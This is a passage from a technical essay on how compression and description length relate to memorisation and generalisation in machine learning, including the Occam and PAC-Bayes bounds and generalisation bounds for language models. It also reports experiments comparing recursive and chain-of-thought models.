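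The first pass takes 218 bits, and 1,000 new answers would take 200, so the excess description length is 18 bits. A model fine-tuned on other questions of the same kind would need 200 bits for the training answers, and this one needs none, so it has memorised 200 bits relative to that reference. The table also shows what happens if the answers are random and the model goes on needing 2 bits for each new one:

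| Measure, in bits | Real answers | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Excess description length | 18 | 0 |
| Requential code, first pass | about 18 | about 0 |
| Requential code, after memorisation | about 218 | about 2,000 |
| Memorisation, compared with a model trained on other questions | 200 | 2,000 |
| Memorisation, compared with the pretrained model | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The requential figures assume that the student answers the same questions, learns as quickly as the teacher and eventually memorises the same answers. They also exclude the small overhead for each message. During the first pass, the teacher soon learns the format, and the student needs about ten of the teacher's answers, at 1.8 bits each, to catch up. Later the teacher becomes certain of the training answers, and the student needs another 200 bits to match that certainty.

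Excess description length excludes the memorised answers because they don't help with new questions. The requential code includes everything the student learns, useful or not. The measure of Morris and colleagues includes only what the reference model lacks. If the pretrained model is the reference, understanding the format also counts as memorisation, and the measure no longer distinguishes the real answers from the random ones.

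David and colleagues instead measure the finished adapter. For a given base model, they look for the smallest compressed file that keeps 90 percent of the adapter's improvement on held-out data. For the same maths data, the file needed 0.41 bits per adapter value on the language model Qwen2.5-7B and 1.03 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a closely related model specialised in maths. Each adapter has about 40 million values, so the files are about 17 million and 42 million bits.

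The specialised model needs the larger file, but the two files don't have to produce the same change, because the target is 90 percent of each model's own improvement. The lengths also depend on the compression method, and a better method might produce much smaller files. Even so, the comparison shows that the number of bits depends on more than the training data.

A compressed adapter can also work better than the full one. David and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths questions with correct final answers but explanations taken from other questions. Its accuracy on a standard set of school maths problems fell from 77.6 to 23.7 percent. When they compressed the adapter heavily, accuracy rose to 82.9 percent, above the original model's. Most of the harm came from the adapter's strongest components. Scaling down the adapter's changes to the model recovered much of the lost accuracy, but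 coarse rounding did slightly better than scaling alone.

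## Compression and generalisation

So far, we have mostly measured what a learner extracts from data it has already seen. Compression matters mainly because people expect a learner with a short description of old data to generalise, meaning to predict new data well. The usual argument is that few rules have short descriptions, so it is unlikely that any of them would fit thousands of examples by luck. Many more rules have long descriptions, enough that some will fit any set of examples.

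### The Occam bound

Suppose a learner has to label photographs as showing a cat or not. A rule's training error is the share of the n training examples it gets wrong, and its true error is the probability that it gets a new example wrong. We assume all examples are independent draws from the same source. We fix a prefix code for rules before seeing any examples, and L is the length of a rule's codeword.

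For a single rule chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the probability that the true error exceeds the training error by more than ε. This probability is at most e^(−2nε²). But the learner chooses its rule after seeing the examples, so we need a guarantee that covers every rule at once. If δ is the total risk of failure that we accept, we can give each rule a share δ × 2^(−L) of it. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to this share and solving for ε gives

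true error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

By Kraft's inequality, the shares add up to at most δ. The resulting bound, called the Occam bound, holds with probability at least 1 − δ for all rules at once, including the one the learner picks.

For a rule of 1,000 bits and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.19 with 10,000 examples and 0.06 with 100,000. Requiring greater certainty increases the term very little. With 10,000 examples, reducing δ to one in a million raises it from 0.187 to 0.188.

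A rule that makes no training errors gets a better guarantee. If its true error is p, it labels n examples correctly with probability (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). Dividing up the risk as before gives

true error ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n,

or about 0.07 with 10,000 examples.

This version shows how generalisation depends on compression. A table of the n training labels makes no training errors but takes n bits, so the bound on its true error is at least ln 2, or 0.69, which is worse than the 0.5 from guessing. A rule with no training errors is guaranteed to beat guessing only if its description is shorter than about 0.72 bits per label, so it has to compress the labels.

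The Occam bound holds even if no rule in the code is correct, because it only compares a rule's future errors with its past ones. Solomonoff's guarantee, by contrast, needs a computable source, and minimum description length can choose badly when the model is misspecified. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, warns that guarantees like the Occam bound are easy to misread. They limit how often the procedure fails over many samples, but don't give the probability that the particular rule it selected is good.

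The same bound covers the choice among finished models, and naming one of 100 million takes only 27 bits. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) calculate in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that if someone picks the best of 100 million models on 20,000 validation examples, its error on new data will, with 99 percent probability, exceed its validation error by at most 3.4 percentage points. The formula above gives 2.4 points. They use this result to explain why years of competition on the same test sets have caused so little overfitting.

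### A prior over weights

PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, replace the codewords with a probability distribution over a network's weights. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) The learner fixes a prior P before seeing the data, and training produces another distribution Q. A common version of the bound, for networks drawn at random from Q, is

average true error ≤ average training error + √((D(Q‖P) ln 2 + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n).

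P serves as the reference distribution, but over networks instead of data. D(Q‖P) measures in bits how far training has moved the network from P. If Q puts all its probability on one network, and P gives that network probability 2^(−L), then D(Q‖P) is L and we recover the Occam bound, apart from a small term.

Suppose the prior for a weight is a bell curve centred on 0 with standard deviation 1. If training moves the centre to 0.5 and narrows the standard deviation to 0.1, D is 2.8 bits. If a standard deviation of 0.5 is precise enough, D is 0.6 bits, compared with the 32 bits it takes to store the weight. As with variational codes, weights that don't need to be precise add little to D.

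D is also a code length, by what Lincen Yang and colleagues call the bits-back argument. If a sender draws weights w from Q and encodes them with the code for P, sending them takes −log₂ P(w) bits. But the sender can use the bits of another message to make the random draw, and a receiver who knows Q can recover those bits from the weights. Subtracting the recovered bits leaves D(Q‖P) bits on average.

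The prior must not depend on the training data. Otherwise we could set P equal to Q and get D = 0, which is like designing a code after seeing the string. A prior centred on a pretrained model is valid if the model's pretraining data did not include the new examples.

### Any rule can have a short name

Nothing in the proof determines which rules get the short codewords. We could give the one-bit codeword 0 to the rule that a photograph shows a cat whenever its file size is prime, and the bound would still hold. Sterkenburg traces this objection to Judea Pearl, who derived similar bounds in 1978 and remarked that "the role of *simplicity* was only incidental to the analysis". Any equally small set of rules would have given the same result. Pedro Domingos made the same point in 1999, and in 2020 Daniel Herrmann described an "Anti-Occam algorithm" that selects from small sets of complicated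 rules and has the same guarantee.

The bound is indeed tighter for rules from a small set, whether or not those rules are simple. But a small gap between training error and true error is useful only if the training error is also small. Suppose we list 2^1,000 rules that each label photographs at random. Each rule has a 1,000-bit name, so with 10,000 examples the gap is at most 0.19. The best rule on the list will typically get about 32 percent of the training examples wrong, and adding 0.19 brings the bound to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing. A useful code has to give short names to rules that fit the data, and we can't work out which rules those are from mathematics alone.

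Sterkenburg accepts that no individual rule is simple in every language and looks for simplicity in classes of rules instead. The VC dimension of a class, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced, is the size of the largest set of examples that rules in the class can label in every possible way. It doesn't depend on the language used to describe the rules. Straight lines in a plane can separate some sets of three points in every possible way, but no set of four, so their VC dimension is 3. The sine curves sin(αx) have only one parameter, but their VC dimension is infinite because some value of α fits any labelling of any number of suitably placed points.

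For a class of VC dimension d, with probability at least 1 − δ over n training examples, the gap between training error and true error is at most a constant times √((d + ln(1/δ))/n), whatever source the examples come from. If d is infinite, no such guarantee exists. Sterkenburg concludes that anyone who wants training error to be a reliable guide to true error has to choose a simple class. This is a means-ends argument and doesn't assume that the world is simple. Taken to the extreme, it would lead us to choose a class with one rule, which leaves nothing to learn, so we have to use knowledge of the subject to limit how far we simplify.

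Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, a sequel with the same main title, extends the argument to learners that consider many classes. The learner gives the classes weights w that add up to at most 1, and minimises the training error plus a penalty proportional to

√((d + ln(1/w) + ln(1/δ)) / n).

The term ln(1/w) is the code length needed to name the class, as in a two-part code. The weights still have to be chosen, but no choice removes the penalty for a high VC dimension. This is a better argument for preferring simple classes than for using any particular code.

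### No free lunch

In 1996 David Wolpert proved that all learners are equally good on average if every possible labelling is equally probable. On yes-or-no questions, each learner gets an average of 50 percent of the unseen examples right because, whatever the training labels are, a given new example is labelled yes in half of the labellings that agree with them and no in the other half. Another "no free lunch" theorem states that for every learner there is a task on which it does badly and some other learner succeeds.

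These theorems don't contradict the Occam bound, which also holds when the labels are coin flips. Short rules don't fit such labels. Wolpert's average amounts to assuming that the labels come from the fair-coin baseline, so there is nothing to learn relative to that baseline.

Goldblum and colleagues reply that real data are far from uniform. They used neural networks to compress the labels in several tabular datasets and two photograph datasets, and counted the bits for the network and the decompression program as well as for the labels. Most totals were well below the length of the uncompressed labels, which rules out uniformly random labels with very high confidence.

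They also fed tables about subjects such as airline delays to networks designed for photographs, with one pixel for each column. Such networks detect patterns among neighbouring pixels, but the order of the columns in these tables is arbitrary. The networks still learned, and their compressed sizes gave error bounds fairly close to the measured test errors. In another experiment, the language model GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probability to number sequences that needed longer formulas. Even GPT-2 networks with random weights tended to produce repetitive sequences.

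This rules out the uniform average as a model of the problems people face. It doesn't show that any single code suits all of those problems. Published data sets are also a biased sample, because researchers seldom publish data from which nothing can be learned. Inferring that future data will be compressible because past data were is itself an induction, so it is still subject to David Hume's problem of induction.

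In practice, a learner can hedge by allowing many rules and giving the complicated ones longer codewords. Goldblum and colleagues fitted a high-degree polynomial with a penalty that grew with the degree of each term. It did about as well as, or better than, a low-degree polynomial on small samples and a high-degree one on large samples.

### Bounds for language models

The Occam bound also assumes independent examples. If 10,000 photographs are really 100 photographs copied 100 times each, n is 100, and the bound for a 1,000-bit rule exceeds 1. Words in a text also depend on one another. One remedy is to count whole documents as examples, but language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues obtained a meaningful bound this way, but only by compressing models so heavily that they worked badly.

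Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, use the individual tokens instead. They keep every context in the training text as it is and ask how well the model would predict a freshly drawn next token. If C is the model's code length divided by the number of training tokens, V is the number of possible tokens, and Σ measures how much the loss varies, the gap between this expected loss and the training loss is at most

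C ln V + (Σ + √2)√C,

plus whatever accuracy the model loses when its weights are rounded. This formula measures everything in nats, units of 1.44 bits. In their example, each parameter takes 3 bits and there are the usual 20 training tokens per parameter. The gap is then at most about 1.8 nats, or 2.6 bits per token. The training loss is about 2.9 bits, so the model is guaranteed to need no more than about 5.5 bits per token, whereas uniform guessing takes 15.6.

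The bound was evaluated on the Pythia models, whose training data are public, with weights rounded to 4 bits. The largest model, with 12 billion parameters, was left out because the rounding failed. Larger models had better bounds because their losses varied less and rounding harmed them less. But the largest term, C ln V, stayed the same because the number of bits per parameter and the number of tokens per parameter were both fixed. An estimate based on prequential coding suggested that C falls as models grow, but that estimate isn't the length of an actual code for the model.

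Requential codes, which record only how a teacher's choices differ from the student's own predictions, fill this gap. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, Qiu and colleagues obtained better bounds than 4-bit rounding would give even if rounding did not worsen the model's predictions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and Σ at 0.27, the value that Finzi and colleagues expect for very large models, a code of 4 bits per parameter limits the generalisation gap to about 3.1 bits per token, and a code of 1 bit per parameter limits it to about 1.0. Qiu and colleagues also found that the number of bits per parameter falls as a power of model size. If that trend continues, the bound on the generalisation gap will shrink towards zero.

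The bound also worsens, as it should, when a model trains too long on the same data. Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. The training loss kept falling, but the code length rose fast enough that the best guarantee came after about one pass. A code length based on rounded weights can't capture this effect, because those weights take the same number of bits however long training lasts.

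The guarantees are still much weaker than what researchers observe. In a single pass through the data, the actual gap is tiny, which researchers can check by measuring the loss on each batch before training on it. The bounds are useful as an explanation because they show that a billion-parameter model can be simple enough for good performance on its training text to carry over. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge, however, that their argument doesn't explain why trained models are so simple. The bounds also cover only new tokens in old contexts, so they don't guarantee anything about new documents or text the model writes itself.

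### Regret and the generalisation gap

If description length explains generalisation, networks that absorb more bits from the same amount of data should have a larger gap between training and test performance. Lincen Yang and colleagues tested this on 540 image networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The networks differed in depth, batch size and settings meant to prevent overfitting. For each network, they calculated the prequential regret, which is how many more bits it takes to encode the training labels while the network is learning than after it has finished.

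The regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the generalisation gap, whether the gap was measured in loss or in classification errors. A direct estimate of the information in the weights had correlations of only 0.25 and 0.08. Across 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the regret's correlations were again at least 0.9. Three of those networks had negative regret, which can't be a description length. They had barely learned the training data, so the theory doesn't apply to them.

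Part of this correlation follows from how the two quantities are defined. When a network fits its training labels almost perfectly, encoding them with the trained network takes almost no bits. Its regret is then close to the full prequential code length, which is a sum of losses on labels it had not yet been trained on. Its generalisation gap is close to its test loss, because its training loss is near zero. The experiment therefore largely compares performance on unseen data during training with performance on unseen data at the end. It supports using regret as a practical warning of overfitting, but is weaker evidence that short descriptions cause good generalisation.

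The accompanying theorem does not close the gap either. It applies to a fixed pool of examples divided at random into training and test sets, and its bound includes the bits needed to specify the division. For deterministic training, that term alone makes the bound so loose that every test prediction could be wrong. This is because a description that specifies the division could also assign the correct label to every training example and a wrong label to every test example.

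For linear models, Dwivedi and colleagues proved that their complexity measure, based on description length, bounds the average prediction error at the training inputs. They also used a practical version of the measure to decide how strongly to penalise large weights. With little data, this method was competitive with cross-validation and took less computation.

### Compression scores and benchmarks

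People usually want a language model to answer questions or write programs, and text prediction is a means to that. In 2024 Yuzhen Huang and colleagues compared about 30 public language models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics, and measured how many bits per character each model needed to encode new text from related sources. Models that needed fewer bits had higher average scores. In each of the three areas the relation was nearly linear, with a correlation of about −0.95.

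This is strong evidence that compression and ability are correlated in models trained mainly to predict text. It doesn't show that one causes the other, since larger models with more training data improve on both. The correlation can also fail when models are trained for something other than predicting text. In the EpiGen experiments, the learner's benchmark scores rose while its predictions of real text became slightly worse. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving tasks. This can greatly improve a model's score on a mathematics benchmark without improving its compression of ordinary text, so a compression score may understate the model's ability.

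### Outside the training domain

All these bounds assume that new examples come from the same source as the old ones. A rule with a true error of 1 percent will be wrong every time on a source that produces only the examples in that 1 percent.

A preference for short rules can even make generalisation worse. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of recognising strings that consist of some 0s followed by the same number of 1s. If the training data are all strings of up to four symbols, only 01 and 0011 qualify. A rule that lists those two strings can be shorter than one that counts. It makes no errors on the training data, but it wrongly rejects 000111.

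A language model can work through a problem by chain-of-thought reasoning or by recursion. In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes all its steps into one text and can read everything written so far. A recursive model starts a fresh text for each subproblem and passes only the answer back. A chain-of-thought model can imitate a recursive one with at most a constant factor more parameters, so the Occam bound gives the recursive model little advantage on problems from the training source.

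For the experiment, they trained small transformers of both kinds to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit. The worked solutions in training had at most 595 tokens. This table shows the percentage of correct answers on new problems:

| Length of worked solution | Chain of thought | Recursive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 times the limit | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 79.0 | 99.3 |
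| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 24.5 | 99.3 |
| 3 to 5 times | 10.1 | 92.4 |
| More than 5 times | 9.7 | 76.4 |

On the longest problems, the chain-of-thought model did about as well as guessing a digit. To find out what such models learn, the researchers planted shortcuts in the training data. In one case, the correct answer always matched a value earlier in the full text. When they broke this link, the chain-of-thought model's accuracy fell to 7.0 percent, and 92.7 percent of its answers were the planted value. The recursive model, which couldn't see that value, still got 87.3 percent right.

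Chenxiao Yang and colleagues also prove that some shortcuts must fail. Suppose a learner finds a rule for the full text that is shorter than any rule that fits the training data using only the current subproblem. This shorter rule must get some training subproblem wrong when that subproblem appears alone. Otherwise it would also fit the training data using only the current subproblem, which is impossible because every rule that does so is longer.

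The theorem applies to any learner that finds such a rule, but it doesn't establish that a trained transformer will find one. Recursion also doesn't help with unfamiliar subproblems. The recursive model's accuracy fell on the longest problems because some of their subproblems were longer than any in training. Hiding the text around a subproblem in effect gives an infinite code length to every rule that uses that text. The researchers could hide it because they knew in advance that the subproblem's answer doesn't depend on it.
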